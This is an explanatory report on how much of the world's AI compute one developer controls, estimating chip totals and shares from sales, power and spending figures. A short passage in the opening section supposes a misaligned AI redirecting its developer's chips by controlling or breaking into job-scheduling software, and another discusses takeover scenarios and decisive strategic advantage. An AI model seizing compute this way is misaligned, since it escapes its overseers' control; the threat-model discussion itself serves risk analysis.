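# How Much of the World's AI Compute One Developer Could Control

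## What it means to control a share of the world's AI compute

AI compute is the computing power of the data-centre chips that train and run AI models. Companies buy these chips by the hundred thousand, and most of the largest AI companies say they would buy more if they could get them. Since supply is short, the share one company controls affects how good its models can be and how many customers it can serve. Some writers on AI risk ask whether one company, or an AI system inside it, could gather enough chips to get ahead of everyone else.

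Most of these companies are frontier developers, meaning companies or divisions that train the most capable models. Those with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was a separate company called xAI before it became the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX.

### The chips and the work they do

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that specialises in doing many simple calculations at once. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. These chips are expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a release price of $34,000 for the H100,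 Nvidia's 2022 Hopper chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is the source of most public figures on compute.

What counts as AI compute is a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts dedicated accelerators from the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to a well-known scenario about superhuman AI, instead sets a minimum speed, just below that of Nvidia's best chip of 2021. Both exclude the processors in phones and laptops.

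Developers use the chips for training, inference, and research. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or do work for customers. Research is everything before the training run that produces a released model, and it is bigger than people tend to assume. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, count experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training whole models that the developer never releases as research.

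Training, research and inference use the same kind of arithmetic, so they can run on the same chips. A developer can move chips from serving customers to research, or the reverse. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference on one side and research and training on the other, after leaning towards research and training in 2024. Some chips suit one job better than another, but to a first approximation a developer has one pool of compute to divide, so the total matters more than the size of any single training run.

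### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Because AI chips differ so much, their compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by counting chips. A chip's H100e value is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, divided by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. These operations use numbers of eight binary digits, a format now common in both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them provide about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 comes out at about 0.66.

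Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, but it warns that the unit is an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. A November 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips* scored hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. By that measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So a developer whose chips are newer than average probably has a larger share of useful capacity than its share of H100e suggests.

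The other common measure is electrical power. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and companies usually describe data centres in gigawatts, or billions of watts. A gigawatt figure can refer to IT power, which is the peak draw of the servers and networking equipment, or to facility power, which includes cooling and other losses and is typically 10 to 70 per cent higher. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90 per cent probability that this meant IT power. If so, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. If it meant facility power, the total was just over a million.

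The conversion rate between gigawatts and H100e also changes with each chip generation. Including its share of server and networking power, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's GB200, from the later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. A gigawatt therefore runs about 690,000 H100e of H100s or about 1.2 million H100e of GB200s. This is how OpenAI could roughly quadruple its computing power in both 2024 and 2025 while tripling its electrical power.

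### Four kinds of control

A company can control a chip in at least four ways, and it can have one kind of control without the others. The basic distinction is between the chips' owner and their user, which runs its work on them, often under a rental contract. Epoch AI's table of the largest AI data centres lists owners and users in separate columns, and the names often differ.

The clearest way to control compute is to own it, as Meta owns the Prometheus data centre, where it runs its own work. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. An owner can use its chips, rent them out or sell them, and it gets rented chips back when a customer's contract ends. But outside investors hold part of some data centres and lenders take others as collateral, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally.

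Renting gives a company the use of chips for as long as the contract runs. In 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre of roughly 300,000 H100e in Memphis, Tennessee. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the price at $1.25 billion a month and relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX was willing to rent out the site because it had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link it to its other data centres. Anthropic's access is guaranteed for only a few months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that the two companies filed with the US securities regulator. Under the terms SpaceX filed in June, either side could have ended the deal by early November 2026. Under those Anthropic filed in October, which cover two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, neither side can give notice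 before January 2027, and the first agreement could end by early April.

A division inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, gets its chips by allocation from the parent. Google owns more AI compute than any other firm, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, by Google's own account, about half of it goes to the cloud business. That business serves Google's models to businesses and rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as content recommendation systems. The parent can change the split at any time without buying more chips. Meta seems to have done something similar. Outside estimates had its compute divided about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, and the company then prioritized frontier AI.

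The last form of control is the power to decide what runs on the chips, including switching them from one job to another. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute and has this power over most of it. It doesn't have this power over the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Those chips run only inference for OpenAI's models, and until April 2026 OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue, but it couldn't have told Microsoft to use them for a training run instead. Epoch AI excludes these chips from OpenAI's total. Including them might raise the total by up to a quarter.

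Direction, meaning the ability to decide what chips work on, matters most when the concern is a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Without owning or leasing any chips, such an AI could decide what its developer's chips worked on until somebody noticed, if it scheduled the developer's computing jobs or broke into the software that schedules them.

Any figure for a share of compute depends on whether it counts ownership or use. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses it, so a table that mixes the two measures counts it twice. Use is generally the better guide to who can build the strongest models, while ownership is more useful for judging who could cut off a developer's access to compute.

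### Stock and additions

A developer's share also depends on the total it is measured against. That total can be the stock, which is all AI compute in operation at a given date, or additions, which are what companies install over a period such as a year. A developer with 10 per cent of the stock may account for 40 per cent of additions, and in a market growing this quickly, its share of additions soon matters more.

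Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025. For that to happen, companies had to add twice as much compute during the year as had existed at the start of it, so two-thirds of the compute at the end of the year was new. If the stock triples again, eight-ninths of the total is less than two years old. More generally, suppose the stock multiplies by $g$ each year, and a developer starts with a share $s$ of the stock and takes a share $a$ of the additions. Ignoring the few chips that wear out, its share of the stock a year later is

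$$s' = \frac{s}{g} + a\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right).$$

With $g = 3$, the old share counts for one-third of the new one and the share of additions for two-thirds. Here is what happens to two imaginary developers, one rich in old chips and the other buying heavily:

| | Share of additions, every year | Share of stock at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
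| Rich in old chips | 10% | 40% | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| Buying heavily | 40% | 10% | 30% | 37% | 39% |

The heavy buyer is ahead within a year, so a large existing fleet keeps its owner in the lead only briefly. A company that wanted to dominate the world's compute would need to acquire most of the new chips for two or three years in a row, but it would not need to take anyone's existing chips.

The assumption that total capacity triples each year may be a little high for the years ahead. Epoch AI estimated growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continues, growth in total capacity will also settle towards 2.5-fold a year. The formula then gives additions a weight of 60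 per cent instead of 67, and the heavy buyer still overtakes within the year.

Chips take a quarter or two to be delivered and installed, so at the end of 2025, when makers had sold about 20 million H100e in all, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. A given fleet is therefore a larger share of the operating stock than of cumulative sales. The formula also assumes that developers don't transfer old chips to one another, but the Colossus 1 lease moved about 300,000 H100e from one frontier developer to another without adding to the world total.

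### Why the question is asked

In many accounts of how AI could go badly wrong, a single AI project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Usually its models become good enough to do AI research, the research produces better models, and the lead keeps growing. The project needs chips at every step, first to run experiments and then to run enough copies of its improved models to matter outside the laboratory. These scenarios therefore assume that one project can get enough hardware, whether or not their writers discuss it. AI 2027 is unusual in coming with an explicit hardware forecast.

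The end point of such a scenario is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. This is a stricter condition than the ability to cause a catastrophe, since an AI that wrecked civilisation and itself would not have had such a lead. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to the actor's situation, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage from a given amount of compute is also relative. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023 came to about 100,000 H100e, a third of what Anthropic later rented at a single site. An amount that would once have put its holder far in front is now unremarkable, which is why the question is about shares.

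How much of the world's AI compute one developer could control involves three questions. The first is what share the leading developers have now, which can be estimated to within a factor of two or so from chip sales, company filings and power figures. The second is what share one of them could buy if its income grew much faster than its rivals', which depends on money, contracts and how many chips the factories can make. The third is what share would be decisive. There is much less data on this, because the answer depends on how compute turns into capability and on what the rest of the world does with its remaining chips.

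## Estimating the world total from chip sales and power

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so any world total is an estimate. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that listed chipmakers publish. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives the number of chips sold, and multiplying by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives their compute in H100 equivalents (H100e). Adding up all the makers gives the world total, which is the denominator for any developer's share.

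### From revenue to chips

The method works best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. In the fiscal year ending in January 2025, that revenue was $102.3 billion. Nvidia doesn't publish sales by chip model, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the revenue among models using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

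For example, Nvidia sold about $11 billion of its new Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the main Blackwell chip, the GB200. At the middle of that range, $11 billion in sales is about 300,000 chips, or about 750,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e each. The price range alone changes this estimate by about 12 per cent either way.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed shipment figures that provide a test of the result. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100e, the model's total was about 10.7 million and Huang's was 11.5 million, so the model was about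 7 per cent low. The test is a little weaker than it looks because, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch AI fixed a bug in January 2026, found that its Hopper count then exceeded Huang's, and raised its price assumptions to bring the count down.

Sales are harder to estimate for the other chip makers. Google gets its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of it to Google's TPUs. Since TPUs had no market price, Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then assuming a profit margin of around 60 per cent for Broadcom. This gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPUv7 that costs about $5,000 to make. Epoch AI must also estimate which TPU generations Broadcom was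 making in each quarter. When it revised those estimates and its assumed margins in January 2026, its estimate of TPU compute rose by 36 per cent, though the estimated number of chips rose by only 5 per cent.

The main evidence for Amazon is a company statement from February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, or about 0.9 million H100e. AMD combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in one revenue figure, so Epoch AI estimates the split. Huawei publishes even less, so Epoch AI combines outside estimates, which differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Epoch AI relies more on SemiAnalysis's work because it is more detailed, and gets 530,000 H100e for the year. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose 110,000 data-centre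 chips of 2025 come to less than 30,000 H100e.

Nvidia accounts for more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Trainium2 and Huawei's chips add about 1.6 million, leaving about 5 million, mostly TPUs and AMD chips. Nvidia's sales are the best documented, and because they make up about two-thirds of the total, errors in the estimates for other makers have a limited effect on it. When Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, the world total fell by less than 4 per cent. The TPU revision can't have changed it by more than about 7 per cent.

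### The total in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI was citing about 20 million. Most of the difference is probably because the figures cover sales up to different dates. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 16 million at the end of September 2025 and 20 million at the end of December. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million of the newer GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's supply by speed.

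Recent growth in quarterly sales gives a rough total for 2026. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* is about 26 per cent a quarter. Starting from quarterly sales of 4 million H100e, this gives sales of about 5, 6.3 and 8 million in the first three quarters of 2026, and a cumulative total near 39 million at the end of September. The 4 million is the difference between two rounded numbers, so the September total could be anywhere from 35 to 45 million. The same trend gives just under 50 million by the end of December.

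The trend may not hold exactly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no revenue from it by July. TPU shipments, however, are speeding up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total and more than twice the compute of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had by early that year.

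### Chips sold and chips running

All of these totals count chips sold, some of which are not yet running. Nvidia often sells to a server manufacturer, which builds the chips into servers and ships them to a data centre for installation. Epoch AI has little direct evidence on how long this takes and assumes between half a quarter and two quarters, with a central value of one quarter. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a gap of about three months between delivery and first income, and by the end of that year it reported only weeks. Delays can also affect the whole industry, as in early 2025, when many GB200 systems sat idle for months because their racks overheated.

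The lag matters so much because sales grow so fast. If cumulative sales multiply by $g$ each year and every chip takes $L$ years to start work, the fraction of sold chips that are running is

$$\frac{\text{running}}{\text{sold}} = g^{-L}.$$

With $g = 3$, 76 per cent of chips are running if the lag is one quarter and 58 per cent if it is two. Epoch AI accounts for the lag by reading its sales series at an earlier date, which gives about 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 with a one-quarter lag and about 12 million with two. If quarterly sales stopped growing, the number of chips waiting would stay constant and become a shrinking share of the total.

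Assuming the same delay for every chip underestimates how many are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start work almost at once. If sales triple every year, 56 per cent of all chips sold are running. Assuming that every chip waits a year would give 33 per cent, and using the average wait of eight months would give 48 per cent. This underestimate, together with CoreWeave's shorter installation times, makes 16 million a better guess than 12 million.

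Any developer's share depends on the estimate of the world total. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

| World total at the end of 2025 | OpenAI's share, central estimate | Share across OpenAI's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e (all chips sold) | 8.7% | 6–11% |
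| 16 million (one-quarter lag) | 10.9% | 8–14% |
| 12 million (two-quarter lag) | 14.5% | 10–18% |

The 8.7 per cent figure is not a like-for-like comparison, since OpenAI's total covers only chips in working data centres and the 20 million includes chips not yet installed. But 14.5 per cent is probably too high, because the lag also affects the estimate of OpenAI's compute. If chips take longer to reach data centres, more of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts must consist of older chips, which do less work per watt. Epoch AI finds that uncertainty about the lag moves its estimate of compute per gigawatt between 0.83 and 1.16 times the central value. With a two-quarter lag and the lower multiplier, OpenAI had about 1.44 million H100e, or 12 per cent of 12 million. With a half-quarter lag and the higher multiplier, it had about 2 million out of 17.4 million, which is also close to 12 per cent. So uncertainty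 about the lag changes the share much less than the table implies, at least for a developer whose fleet Epoch AI infers from power.

That correction can't be made for SpaceXAI, whose chips Epoch AI mostly counts directly. SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100e were 3.1 per cent of all AI compute sold, 3.8 per cent of 16 million H100e and 5.1 per cent of 12 million H100e.

### Checking the total against power and spending

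Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's chips imply about 945 H100e per megawatt of IT power, so 16 million H100e would need about 17 gigawatts, plus cooling and other losses. A July 2026 guide linked from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Chips sold up to the end of March, about 25 million H100e, would have been running by then and would need about 26 gigawatts before cooling. The two estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because the guide probably relied on the same chip counts.

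Data centres are better evidence because they are visible in satellite images. Before Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 total, Epoch AI had estimated it from two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, using satellite images and Amazon's statements. It estimated that the sites held about a million chips, then guessed what fraction of Amazon's fleet that was. The guess was too low, which led to an estimate of 2.5 million for the total. If the site estimates are right, Amazon's figure of 1.4 million means that nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips were at those two sites. Counting chips at known sites gives a minimum for the total, but estimating the total itself takes a good deal of guesswork.

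Spending is a more independent check, but a dollar buys very different amounts of compute depending on who spends it. The table shows Epoch AI's price estimates divided by each chip's H100e value.

| Chip | Approximate price paid | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200, bought in 2025 | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
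| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, bought in 2025 | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 |

Google and Amazon pay roughly what their chips cost to make plus a supplier's margin, while everyone else also pays Nvidia's profit. A company's share of world spending on chips can therefore differ greatly from its share of world compute.

Investment across the industry is roughly consistent with estimated chip sales. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The quarterly trend above implies sales of about 29 million H100e over the year, or roughly $34,000 of investment per H100e. That is a little over twice the price per H100e of the GB200 chip alone, but the investment also has to cover servers, networking, buildings and power equipment, some of it for data centres that will open later. If sales were 60 million,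 the budget would barely cover the chips at Nvidia's prices. If they were 10 million, companies would be spending $100,000 per H100e, which is hard to believe. This check therefore rules out an error of much more than a factor of two in the sales estimate.

Growth rates are a closer test. The largest data-centre companies have raised their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year, and chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that new compute grows 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.7-fold in 2025. AI taking a larger share of each company's budget could explain some of the gap, and would fit the evidence from Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's chips and equipment made up about 30 per cent of those two companies' capital expenditure in 2024, after the share grew rapidly in 2023.

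### What the count leaves out

Most of the omissions are small compared with the uncertainty about the lag. Epoch AI's total is too high because it doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired. But sales have grown so fast that chips sold before 2024 make up only about a tenth of the 20 million, and many of them are still working.

Smuggling hardly affects the world total. The count already includes chips smuggled into China, because Nvidia sold them to buyers elsewhere, but it assigns them to the wrong country and owner. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At Nvidia's prices, that is 100,000 to 200,000 H100e, at most 1 per cent of the end-2025 total.

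Chips that Chinese companies make and don't report are a gap in the estimate. Even if Huawei had made twice as many chips in 2024 and 2025 as Epoch AI believes, though, the total would rise by less than 4 per cent. An error of that size would matter a lot for estimating China's share, which Bogaart and colleagues put at about 10 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022, but very little for estimating OpenAI's.

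Epoch AI also leaves out several smaller chip programmes. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras also have chips. Epoch AI thinks all of these together are probably under 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. If they were the full 10 per cent, OpenAI's share would fall from 10.9 to 9.8 per cent. Epoch AI leaves out gaming chips as well. These can run small models but are poorly suited to large AI workloads, and data-centre products bring in close to 90 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

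### Peak speed and inference

The H100e unit distorts shares more than any of these gaps because it doesn't account for how fast a chip can get data. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one, so it can spend much of its time during inference waiting for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and about three-quarters more memory, yet both count as one H100e. Large models also run across many chips, so the links between chips matter too.

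Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity and 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute over the same year, which gives a rough idea of how large the distortion is. Suppose the world began that year with 1 unit of each. By the end it had added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of inference capacity, so each H100e of new chips provided about 2.25 times as much inference capacity as an H100e of old ones. A developer with 10 per cent of the world's H100e would then have nearly 13 per cent of its agentic inference capacity if all its chips were new, and less than 6 per cent if all of them were old.

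Real fleets mix chip types, so the true spread between developers is smaller. The calculation also applies only to inference on long tasks, and training may depend more on raw speed. Still, two developers with equal H100e totals could differ by up to a factor of two in how many AI agents they can run. Choosing 12 million rather than 16 million as the world total changes a developer's share by less than that.

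## Who owns AI chips and which developers use them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Companies rank quite differently by chips owned than by chips used. Google owns the most, while OpenAI, which owns almost none, probably uses the most.

### From capital spending to chips

Companies publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets, but not how many chips it buys. A rough conversion takes the part of capex that goes on AI servers and divides it by the cost of those servers per H100e:

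$$\text{H100e added} = \frac{K \times f}{c}$$

Here $K$ is the year's capex, $f$ is the fraction spent on AI servers, and $c$ is the server cost per H100e.

Meta is a fairly easy case because it buys most of its chips from Nvidia. Its capex in 2025 was $72 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Meta provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's roughly $200 billion in data-centre revenue that year, so Meta paid Nvidia about $26 billion and $f$ was a little over a third. A GB200 system with its networking costs just under $50,000 per chip, or just under $20,000 per H100e. Dividing $26 billion by $20,000 gives 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Nvidia fleet grew by 1.24 million H100e over the year, from 0.60 to 1.84 million. The match shows that the price is about right, but it doesn't independently confirm the total, since both figures rely on the same 13 per cent.

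The fraction $f$ is hard to estimate because no hyperscaler reports it, so Epoch AI works mainly from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and outside analysts divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. The research firm Omdia, counting chips instead of dollars, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 against 224,000 for Meta, which gives Microsoft nearly the same share.

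Epoch AI then checks those shares against capital expenditure. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed constant, Nvidia's part of Meta's budget would have shrunk in 2025, even as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the figure to 13 per cent. It also corrects for price, because hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 per cent less than other buyers and so get more chips per dollar than average. If $h$ is their share of sales and $d$ the discount, the correction factor is $(1 - hd)/(1 - d)$. When $h$ is one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

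Capital spending is a poor guide to how much compute Google and Amazon own, because both design their own chips and Amazon also spends heavily on retail. Google's capital expenditure was about $90 billion in 2025, a quarter more than Meta's, but Epoch AI estimates that Google's fleet grew by 3.6 million H100e and Meta's by 1.5 million. Google therefore spent $25,000 per H100e added, and Meta spent $49,000. Amazon has the highest capital expenditure of all, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. A company's share of the industry's spending can therefore misstate its share of compute by a factor of two.

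Servers are only part of the cost of a data centre. The largest one Epoch AI knows of, Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and a capital cost of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e. The cost per H100e is high partly because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells, so each H100e needs more building space and power equipment.

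### The owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table divides the 20 million H100e sold by owner. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are Epoch AI estimates reported by longform.social, and the last row is the remainder.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of chips sold |
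|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | about 17% |

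Google leads because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the total TPU stock at almost 4 million H100e (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), up from about 0.9 million a year earlier. TPUs rose from roughly 14 to 19 per cent of all AI compute during 2025, which probably accounts for much of the hyperscalers' gain. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's output was falling by the end of the year. In the quarter to January 2026, the five companies accounted for only slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth.

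"Everyone else" is mostly neoclouds, smaller companies whose business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, by far the largest, has its own row. Nvidia also reports a "sovereign AI" category, which made up 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, and governments mainly sponsor them. Some owners are outside the cloud business. Tesla, for instance, reported 120,000 H100e for training its driving software.

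The Chinese figure needs the most care because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 13 per cent, which is consistent with the roughly 10 per cent that Bogaart and colleagues give. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian clouds, so they would be subtracted from the bottom row, not from the hyperscalers' shares. Counting rented chips would raise China's share of use but not its share of ownership. Oracle, for example, rents AI chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

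Hyperscalers have spent much more in 2026 than in 2025. The four other than Amazon spent about $307 billion in 2025, and Amazon spent more than any of them, so the total was above $415 billion. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) puts expected spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, part of which goes on leases and power contracts for future sites. At Meta's 2025 capex per H100e, $700 billion would buy 14 million H100e, and at Google's it would buy 28 million. The sales trend implies about 29 million H100e worldwide in 2026. Seventy per cent of that, the hyperscalers' share of the existing stock, is 20 million, which is between the two estimates, so their share of additions looks much like their share of the stock.

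It is less clear whether the hyperscalers can keep this up. Bogaart and colleagues report that their capex has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capex was on course to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep buying at the same rate.

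Cloud market share is a poor proxy for who owns and uses AI chips, though people sometimes use it because analysts publish it every quarter. Amazon has long had the highest cloud revenue, ahead of Microsoft and Google, but is third in AI compute. Much cloud revenue comes from ordinary servers and storage. Chips that a company uses itself earn no cloud revenue, so Meta, which had no cloud division, would have a share of zero despite owning 11 per cent of the world's AI compute. Some chips also count twice, because Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again. A customer that is almost certainly Microsoft provided 72 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Google's cloud revenue includes what businesses pay for its Gemini models as well as rent for chips.

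### The users

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five frontier developers use. The shares below are relative to a world total of 16 million running H100e, the better guess for the end of 2025.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of running chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google's fleet and a guess at DeepMind's part |
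| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | Its data centres |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent. If only 12 million chips were running, their share would have been about half. The rest of the world's AI compute went to recommendation systems, image and video generation, robotics, biology, weaker language models and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Frontier developers started the rush for chips, but at the end of 2025 Epoch AI still thought they used less than half of them.

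The order at the top of the table is uncertain. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, since its range extends well above OpenAI's. Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI.

### OpenAI, from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity year by year. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate OpenAI's chips, assuming that the chips added each year resembled those Nvidia sold that year, with a short delay for installation. The assumption is reasonable because OpenAI rented mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so old chips stayed in its fleet while new ones arrived.

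Epoch AI first adjusts OpenAI's power figure, which is rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, may refer to facility power instead of IT power, and may come from a slightly inaccurate internal total. It treats each of these uncertainties as a range and gets a median of 1,950 megawatts, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

The next step turns power into chips. Servers account for 1,275 of the 1,450 or so watts that each H100 takes up, and networking and other equipment for the rest. With the same allowance for GB200s, a megawatt runs about 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s, so the answer depends on how many of each OpenAI had. Taking Epoch AI's estimates for successive years and subtracting shows how the mix changed:

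| Period | Power added | H100e added | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 515 |
| 2024 | 0.4 GW | 283,000 | about 710 |
| 2025 | 1.3 GW | 1,357,000 | about 1,040 |
| Total | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 920 |

The early chips included A100s, Nvidia's generation before the H100, which do much less per watt. In 2024 nearly all the chips were H100s or H200s. About two-thirds of the new power in 2025 must have gone to Blackwell chips for compute to reach 1,040 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI added over three-quarters of its compute that year, so the estimate depends heavily on how quickly Blackwells reached its data centres.

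The range of 1.25 to 2.19 million is wide mainly because there is a small chance that OpenAI meant facility power, and because the exact mix is not public.

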